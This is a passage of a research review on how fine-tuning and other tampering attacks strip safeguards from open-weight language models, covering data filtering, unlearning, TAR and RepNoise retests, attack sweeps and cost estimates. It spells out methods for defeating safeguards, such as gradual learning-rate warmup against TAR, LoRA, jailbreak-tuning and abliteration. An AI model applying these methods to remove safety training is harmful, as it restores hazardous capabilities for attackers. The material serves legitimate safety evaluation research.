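Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge that helps in making biological weapons. Capability is the model's average accuracy on three general tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two so that a safeguard scores low if it makes the model safe by badly damaging its general capability. The integral is the area under the curve of this product. Their published values are all below 1, which suggests that they divided the area by *T* to get an average over the attack.

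Two invented models go through the same 500-step attack, and both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. The table gives the share of dangerous questions each model gets wrong.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Early collapse | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A before-and-after test gives identical results for the two models, but the TRI is 0.402 for the late collapse and 0.258 for the early one. The score is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 while the safeguard holds and 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 once it has failed. With straight lines joining the readings, the area under the score is 4 × 42 + 33 = 201 for the late collapse and 33 + 4 × 24 = 129 for the early one. Dividing each area by 500 steps gives the TRI.

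The TRI depends heavily on how many training steps the evaluator runs. If both attacks ran to 5,000 steps with no further change, the averages would be 0.256 and 0.242, and the two safeguards would look almost equally poor. An attacker who can run 500 steps ends up with an equally dangerous model under either safeguard. The TRI is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

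Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models over 500 steps, using four kinds of attack data. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Three others were versions of Llama 3 8B with such a defence. The best of these had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations and train it to behave safely anyway. It scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. That 0.005 difference means little, because halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022.

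A version trained with TAR, which simulates attacks during training, had the lowest score (reported as 0.145 in one place in the paper and 0.161 in another). Averaged over the attack, this model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong. Guessing among four options would get 75% wrong, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Its general ability had also collapsed.

Many of the curves were uneven, and safety sometimes recovered for a while before falling again. Each test had only 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of up to about five percentage points, so some of the smaller fluctuations may be noise.

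### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

When an attacker fine-tunes a model to undo its safeguards, the model's test score rises quickly in the early training steps, then levels off near the score of the unprotected model. This happens because developers add most safeguards after a model has learned what it knows. Unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a topic, tends to leave much of the knowledge in the weights, as refusal training does. The attacker only has to make that knowledge accessible again. A few examples may be enough, and the model may then answer questions on topics the examples didn't cover.

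If the model never learned the material, each fact has to come from the attacker's training data or follow from something the model has already learned. Performance then rises slowly with more training steps, and mainly on the topics that the data cover.

Evaluators can use this difference to find out what a safeguard did. If a model quickly improves on questions unrelated to the attack data, it must already have had the answers.

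### Reported and retested resistance

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best result Casper and colleagues know of was resistance to several hundred steps. Attackers have repeatedly undone leading methods within dozens of steps, including methods designed specifically to resist tampering. Models that resisted more steps tended to have lost much of their general knowledge and fluency.

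Part of this gap may arise because the claims are measured in examples and the retests in steps. With batches of 64, 10,000 examples take only 156 steps. A defence could therefore withstand 10,000 examples in its inventors' test, fail after 200 steps in someone else's, and still meet the original claim. The rest probably comes from differences in how the teams attacked, which the next section covers.

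*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier papers that fine-tuned language models to bring out hazardous biology knowledge. The papers' longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step run, by Łucki and colleagues, used one example per step, for a total of 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so their model may have processed as many as 64,000 examples. These step counts show how long each team trained, and some teams continued well after their attack had succeeded, so the counts don't show when any defence broke.

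### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to know whether a model would be harder to make harmful if its training data left out the dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material.

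They filtered this text in two stages. First, they used another language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms after checks, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. This caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to, but on a realistic mix of text, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. A small text classifier could then check the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

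The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents there.

The table gives the scores before any attack. In the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the researchers left out questions that a model could answer from the options alone. In the other version, the model did not see the options, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

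| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed.

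For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two defences to the unfiltered model after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. The second combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Before any tampering, these defences did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden.

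#### The fine-tuning attack

The researchers then trained the models on 24,453 scientific papers about hazardous biology. Two passes over the papers, in batches of 16, took about 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and averaged the results. The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed the other defences by more than a factor of ten. Across all the tampering tests, which also included direct interference with the models' internal activations, the filtered models did best in all but one comparison.

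The choice of papers helped the attacker, because the collection includes papers that the test's authors had used to write the questions. It also helped the defence, because the blocklist came from the same collection. A filter might do less well on questions about hazards missing from its blocklist.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, but that doesn't establish how many steps it would take to make the safeguard fail. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), instead describes 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. On either reading, an evaluator who tested one of these models for 500 steps would have learned very little about what an attacker willing to train for longer could do.

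O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers, which showed whether hazardous knowledge was absent or only suppressed. The models with circuit breaking rapidly regained their hazardous knowledge even though the new text was not about hazardous biology, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models did not improve.

Filtering does not work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models from another team, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, these models were only slightly harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to go along with a bad request needs no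 special knowledge and comes back easily.

#### Supplying the answer in the prompt

Filtering fails when the user provides the missing information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. Models with both defences held up better against several attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

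A model with a web browser can look up the abstract. If an evaluator fine-tunes a filtered model for 10,000 steps and tests it without tools, the model could score low, while an attacker who combines fine-tuning with a search tool might get much better results.

The result calls for caution for other reasons too. The models were weak for their size, and the unfiltered one scored only 18 percentage points above guessing on the multiple-choice test, which leaves little room for scores to rise with training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, and the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues think the two results together suggest that filtering can work but may depend on the details, which developers rarely publish.

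### Models of genes and proteins

Developers of open-weight models that learn from biological sequences instead of text also filter training data. Evo 2 models DNA, and its training data excluded viruses that infect plants, animals or other complex organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and used it to measure how quickly fine-tuning could restore what the developers had left out.

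The effect of more training steps depended on how closely the attack data resembled the test data. Wei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses, then measured its perplexity (how poorly it predicts a sequence) on the missing species. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. Progress was much slower when they held back a whole genus, a broader group. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but not to the level of the harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

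Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model could rank mutations by their effects, measured by a correlation where 1 is perfect. Over 2,000 fine-tuning steps and 28.9 GPU-hours, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But they got 0.159 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activations. Some of the useful information was therefore already in the model, though its ordinary output showed almost none of it. A curve of scores against steps would have suggested that the model was learning something new.

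Wei and colleagues point out that even the improved correlations are modest and don't amount to a real-world threat. They also had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they couldn't measure exactly how much the filter had removed.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a study that makes this comparison. They trained protein models based on the ESM-2 family at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing the viral proteins hurt the larger models more. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

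Models of every size regained their ability to predict viral sequences, but larger ones needed more computation. The two smallest models needed less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), the 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24. Larger models learned faster per step, but they also had more lost ability to regain. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computation required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, though they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and recovery at the top of their range still cost less than $80.

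### From steps to money

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack takes, because batch sizes vary so much and because training on the same number of tokens takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large.

A standard estimate for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out the updates. For the Deep Ignorance attack, with 6.9 billion parameters and about 300 million tokens, this gives

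6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 has an advertised peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for this kind of work. If the attacker's software achieves 4 × 10¹⁴, the attack takes about 31,000 seconds, or a little under nine hours. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, it costs about $35. Full fine-tuning at this size needs more memory than one H100 has, so an attacker would use two chips for half as long, at about the same price.

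Measurements from the real experiment support the assumed speed. O'Brien and colleagues achieved 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training their models, using a memory-saving method that raised the 6 in the formula to about 8.3. Those numbers also give just under nine hours. For the attacks, they report about 17 hours on two H200s, a chip with more memory than the H100. Maiwald and colleagues take that as the total for all four runs and estimate one full fine-tuning run at about 10 hours and $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170.

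The table compares four attacks at $4 per GPU-hour. The first two rows use the formula above. The GPU times in the other rows come from the researchers' figures.

| Attack | Steps | GPU-hours | Cost | GPU-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperTest attack on an 8-billion-parameter model | 500 | 0.3 | $1 | 2 |
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 | 9 | $35 | 3 |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | 3,000–5,000 | 12–20 | $47–79 | 14 |
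| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,000 | 28.9 | $116 | 52 |

The attack with the most training steps is one of the cheaper ones. The Evo 2 attack used a fifth as many steps but cost about three times as much. Ranking two safeguards by the number of steps they withstand could therefore easily put them in the wrong order.

The tenfold advantage of Deep Ignorance over other defences raises the cost of an attack from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a person able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Casper and colleagues write that an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes, which is realistic if the attacker rents dozens of chips at once. Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $62,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. An attacker gets the trained model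 for free and spends less than a thousandth of that amount on the attack.

These prices cover one successful run. An attacker who tried 20 combinations of settings before finding a good one would spend about $700, and attacking a model with 70 billion parameters would cost ten times as much per run. Both sums are far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Neither includes the cost of the attacker's time and data.

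### Whether the data are the real bottleneck

If computation is this cheap, the safety of a filtered model depends on how hard the missing material is to find. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may become the main obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. That total includes writing the questions, which an attacker would not need, and covers cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable dataset could still cost tens of thousands of dollars, about a thousand times as much as the computation, and require a lot of expert time. The WMDP material is also fairly harmless by design. Dangerous instructions would be harder to collect, and an attacker without relevant training might not be able to tell good ones from bad.

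This argument is much weaker for biological sequences. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant sequences are public. Wei and colleagues also used only public data, and their results suggest that an attacker could do without some of it, because training on a few representative species carries over to close relatives. Filtering a public database out of the training set therefore doesn't protect a model from attackers who download the database and train the model on it.

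The 24,453 papers in the Deep Ignorance attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the facts were already available and most of the effort went into selecting the papers. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter had removed. The practical know-how needed for laboratory work is harder to gather because much of it is never published.

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train a filtered model on them, since the model can read them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, because a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly. That is true of looking up a fact, but less obviously true of a long project in which a novice would not know what to search for or which sources to trust. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders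 do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a browser would still be worse than an unfiltered one. They know of no direct test of this in large models. No one has established how much more dangerous a model becomes for each extra dollar spent on its training data, which an evaluator would need to know to set a realistic attack budget.

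## How do results change with the attacker's method and settings?

Two attackers can train the same model for the same number of steps, at the same cost, and get very different results, because the outcome also depends on the training data, the learning rate, and whether they train all the weights or use LoRA. Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changes the outcome. Much of the evidence for this comes from two defences that looked strong in 2024 but failed when another team retested them.

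### Two defences and their retest

The better known of the two is TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to keep weapons-related science out of a model even after an attacker fine-tuned it. They first trained Llama 3 8B so that hazardous text produced near-random activity inside the model, which lowered its WMDP-Bio score to about 25%, the level of guessing. They then simulated fine-tuning attacks during further training and adjusted the weights to make such attacks fail. After testing 28 attacks, they called TAR the first method robust to the red-teaming they considered.

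Sources differ on how many steps TAR is claimed to resist. The retest described below gives the claim as up to 5,000 steps. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", which is consistent with the 500 steps that O'Brien and colleagues list for the same work.

Rosati and colleagues developed the other defence, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. They fine-tuned a defended Llama 2 model on up to 10,000 harmful examples and reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. They acknowledged that a high enough learning rate could break the defence.

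Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the two teams' published models and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that each team claimed its model could withstand, but small changes reversed both conclusions.

#### Running the same attack again

The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on random shuffling and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

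TAR failed in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed and a third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times using the original code. The best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the score of Llama 3 8B without the defence.

The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new runs, so neither team had misreported its results. Each had tried an unreliable attack once and recorded a failure. If an attack works one time in four, a tester who runs it once will probably conclude that the defence holds, but an attacker who runs it ten times has a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Each run costs a few dollars, so the attacker has little reason to stop at one.

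#### Changing the software and the settings

Qi and colleagues next replaced each team's training program with a widely used one and kept the listed settings the same. The attacks became stronger and more consistent, and the model defended with RepNoise was as vulnerable as the original.

Qi and colleagues also looked at how TAR stopped the attacks that failed. In the first few steps of a failed attack, extremely large gradients caused large changes to the weights, and the model's error rose sharply. They suspect that these early updates wrecked the model before the attack could restore its knowledge.

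If so, an attacker only needs to raise the learning rate more gradually. Qi and colleagues did this and then let the rate decline, both of which are ordinary practice in training. The spike mostly disappeared, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost knowledge. Several of the 28 original attacks had used nearly the same settings, but without the more gradual increase. TAR's resistance to them seems to have come from unstable training, a problem that people who fine-tune models already know how to fix.

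#### Averaging over attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA largely broke TAR, but their main results table gave the average over all 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset.

An invented case shows how much an average can hide. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is

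(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 27.9%

A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the safeguard had mostly held, although an attacker who chose LoRA would recover nearly all of the suppressed capability. Adding more failed variations of the same attack would lower the average further without making the model safer. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security, and that anyone reporting an average should account for how similar the attacks are to one another.

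#### Changing the test

Some of the reversal required no attack. The standard WMDP procedure gives a model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on this test. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, the model answered in full sentences. GPT-4o and, separately, human readers matched each answer to one of the options, and the score rose to more than 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge but lost some of its ability to name the right letter.

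A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse on a wider range of general tests, and it complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gave further evidence that TAR and RepNoise had suppressed what the model knew without removing it, as with the circuit-breaking models in the previous section. When Qi and colleagues trained TAR on the harmless biology text that its makers had wanted it to remember, its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour.

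Qi and colleagues studied only two defences, and they acknowledge that both might make attacks harder in some circumstances. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. They compare this with ratings for household safes, such as TL-15, which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Searching over settings

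The retest suggested that evaluators should run a hyperparameter sweep, in which they repeat an attack with many combinations of settings and keep the most effective one, instead of relying on a few hand-picked settings. The learning rate that works best on one model may have no effect on a second and ruin a third. If evaluators all use the same fixed settings, a model can look resistant merely because those settings suit it badly.

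A sweep needs enough trials to find settings that work. If 5% of combinations succeed, four random trials have a 19% chance of finding at least one, and 40 trials have an 87% chance. Software can improve on random choice by using the results so far to pick the next combination.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a public toolkit based on this idea. It is separate from TamperTest, which the previous section described. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, using methods such as TAR and circuit breaking.

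They ran nine attacks on each model. For eight of these, they ran 40 trials per model, or 6,720 training runs in total. They varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024, the prompt format and, where it applied, the size of the LoRA correction. The remaining attack, which alters the model's internal representation of the prompt, takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so they used a single configuration that earlier researchers had found effective.

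After each trial, they gave the model harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test that scores each response from 0 to 1. Refusals lower the score, and specific, convincing answers raise it. They then kept the highest-scoring trial, excluding any that reduced the model's general ability by more than a tenth.

An attacker could easily afford 40 trials. The previous section estimated that a 500-step attack on a model of this size costs about $1, so 40 trials of up to 1,024 steps each should cost less than $100 if the batches are similar in size.

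### What the sweeps found

At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on every model. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the average score for the six attacks that trained models on harmful data.

| Attack | What the training data contain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Harmful answers, with prompts that set another goal against safety | 0.84 |
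| Full fine-tuning | Harmful questions and answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful questions and answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful answers, with a fixed phrase in every prompt | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful questions and answers in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Harmful answers, with prompts that ask for a certain style | 0.76 |

In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker fine-tunes the model to comply with requests that contain a particular jailbreak prompt. The version with competing objectives was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead was small. After Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings, ordinary fine-tuning came within 0.03 of it on average. An evaluator with limited time would probably gain more by tuning the settings of a simple attack than by running an elaborate one with default settings.

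The attack on the prompt's internal representation had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was the only attack not tuned with a sweep, which may partly explain its low ranking.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also made models more harmful. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after the two harmless attacks, compared with 0.85 after the malicious ones. Hossain and colleagues treat the harmless runs as a model of accidental damage by well-meaning users. But they chose the most harmful of 40 trials here too, so 0.35 is closer to the worst accident than to a typical one.

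Two further experiments on a Llama 3.1 model suggest which settings matter. Allowing different optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates) didn't strengthen the attack. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70.

#### Differences between models

Small models scored lower after an attack, which can be mistaken for resistance. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, while the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%, and the small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A developer who tests a small model and assumes a large one in the same family will behave similarly would therefore underestimate the danger.

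Training a model to follow instructions had opposite effects in two families. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were somewhat harder to corrupt than their base versions, with the 4-billion-parameter pair averaging 0.76 and 0.84 respectively. The instruction-tuned Llama models became more harmful than their base versions, especially at the smallest size, because they gave better answers once they complied. Hossain and colleagues have no general rule for predicting this without running the attacks.

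They also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. After LoRA fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the corresponding 8-billion-parameter models. With competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter version. These results give no sign that size protects a model, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest open-weight models in use are much bigger than either.

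#### Differences between graders

TAR had the best results of the five defended models, but its measured advantage over the undefended model depended on which model graded the answers. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. Hossain and colleagues then regraded the answers with a smaller model that other researchers had trained for this purpose. With that grader, TAR averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the first is between worst cases and the second is between averages, but a team that reported only the second would make TAR look much more effective.

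TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from formatting, because the TAR model often gave an answer without its letter. It still scored only 24% with a grader that allowed for this.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each. With four of the defences, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh, their version of TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

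All these scores concern refusals. StrongREJECT measures whether a model will answer a harmful request and how convincing the answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not test models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data, so their results provide little evidence about how such models would fare.

### A weak attack and a strong one

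Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's original paper, so poor tuning could have explained some of the failures. Several defences were also designed to stop less determined attackers. To allow for both possibilities, the team built a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. With batches of 16, that means at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. A full-strength run of 1,024 steps on harmful data alone would process 16,384 harmful examples, counting repeats, or 800 times as many.

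They first ran a 40-trial sweep to find the most effective form of the weak attack on each undefended model. They then tuned the defence's settings to withstand that attack as well as possible. Finally, they ran new sweeps of both the weak and the strong attack against the tuned defence, so that the attacker could adapt to it.

Tuning the defences helped against the weak attack. One defence, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. A tuned version of Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. A tuned version of TAR, another defence, lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned Llama.

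Under the strong attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak test could accurately report that Booster had removed seven-eighths of the harmfulness from Qwen3-8B, but someone who downloaded the same model and trained it with the strong attack would find almost no protection.

The weak test is still useful for closed models that customers can fine-tune on a company's servers. The company can inspect the training data, so an attacker might hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The weak attack resembles this, and a defence that defeats it could be worth having there. An attacker who trains an open-weight model on a private computer has no reason to hide harmful examples, because nobody inspects the data.

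### Whether a few attacks can stand in for many

Evaluators can't run every attack, and attackers will invent new ones after a release. A few tests would be enough if models that resist one attack tended to resist others. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for this pattern.

They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding the public version of TAR gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five of which changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its internal activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it (with LoRA on harmless text, with LoRA on biology papers, and with full fine-tuning on biology papers).

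The table shows some of the results. The first three columns of figures are scores on WMDP-Bio, and the last measures how well the model writes and converses before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
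| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering recovered nearly all the lost knowledge, but an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking worked almost perfectly. The fine-tuning attacks took very little training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples each. A single step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

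TAR was the only defence that held up well, but Che and colleagues give it little credit because the model could barely hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues obtained scores above 60% against TAR, compared with 36% here, but their attacks lasted 1,000 steps. The gentle start that defeats TAR takes longer than Che and colleagues' entire attack. A short attack can therefore reverse the ranking of defences as easily as a badly chosen learning rate can.

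#### The pattern in the results

To look for patterns, Che and colleagues made a table of the gains in WMDP-Bio score, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. If two attacks succeeded on exactly the same models, one column would be redundant. Principal component analysis measures this kind of overlap by replacing the columns with a few weighted combinations of them, chosen to account for as much of the variation as possible.

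Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. When Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, three combinations accounted for 96% of the variation in how well jailbreaks worked. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The first combination mainly separated the two hostile fine-tuning attacks from the rest. Those two also gave quite different results from each other. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to succeed on the same models as some of the simpler prompt attacks.

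These percentages probably overstate how simple the pattern is. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, and eight versions saved during one training run are likely to share weaknesses, so the 65 models are far from 65 independent cases. The second analysis had only nine models, which can vary in at most eight independent directions, so it is less surprising that three directions cover most of the variation. The unexplained 11% in the first analysis could also include the one unusual attack that breaks a particular defence, which is the attack that matters most in a worst-case test.

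#### Predicting an unseen attack

Che and colleagues then tested whether tampering could predict how well new prompt attacks would work. The better of the two hostile fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

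Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a new prompt might extract, with occasional exceptions. Some weaker tampering attacks better predicted which models a prompt attack would break. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompting, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

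Che and colleagues held back prompt attacks in these tests, but not new forms of fine-tuning. The results are directly useful for closed models, where new prompts are the main unknown. Developers of open-weight models also need to know whether current fine-tuning attacks predict future ones. The difference between the two hostile fine-tuning attacks in the study is a reason to doubt that one such attack could reliably predict another.

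### Choosing a battery of attacks

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both belong in any set of tests for an open-weight model, each with its own sweep and several random seeds. They were close to the strongest attack in TamperBench and usually stronger than any prompt in Che and colleagues' tests. Neither can replace the other, because an attack that fails with one may succeed with the other. When the developers of the TAR defense tested it, LoRA broke it while most of the full fine-tuning runs failed.

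Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning is worth adding to tests of refusals because it was often the strongest attack. The other two kinds of jailbreak-tuning and the French version are the best candidates for removal because they work in a similar way and their averages were 0.05 to 0.08 lower. But another attack was strongest on 7 of the 21 models, so an evaluator should try the full set on at least one model from the same family before removing any attacks.

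Fine-tuning on harmless text will rarely find the worst case, but it takes little compute and shows whether a safeguard removed knowledge or only suppressed it. That helps an evaluator decide how long to run the main attacks.

Large collections of jailbreak prompts add the least to an estimate of the maximum once the evaluator has fine-tuned the model. This may not hold for a model whose developer has trained it to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler, known methods can defeat such safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running a model on their own hardware can often manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort than retraining it. A test battery therefore needs at least one strong prompt attack and one that interferes with activations, such as abliteration, even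 if fine-tuning fails completely, because that is when the simpler attacks matter most.

A fixed list of attacks also can't include one designed for the particular safeguard. Qi and colleagues found the weakness in TAR by watching how an attack failed and then fixing the attack. They consider such adaptive attacks essential to any claim that a safeguard withstands a determined adversary. Designing them takes a skilled person's time, which is harder to budget for than computing, and the developer who built the safeguard may not be the best person to look for its flaws.

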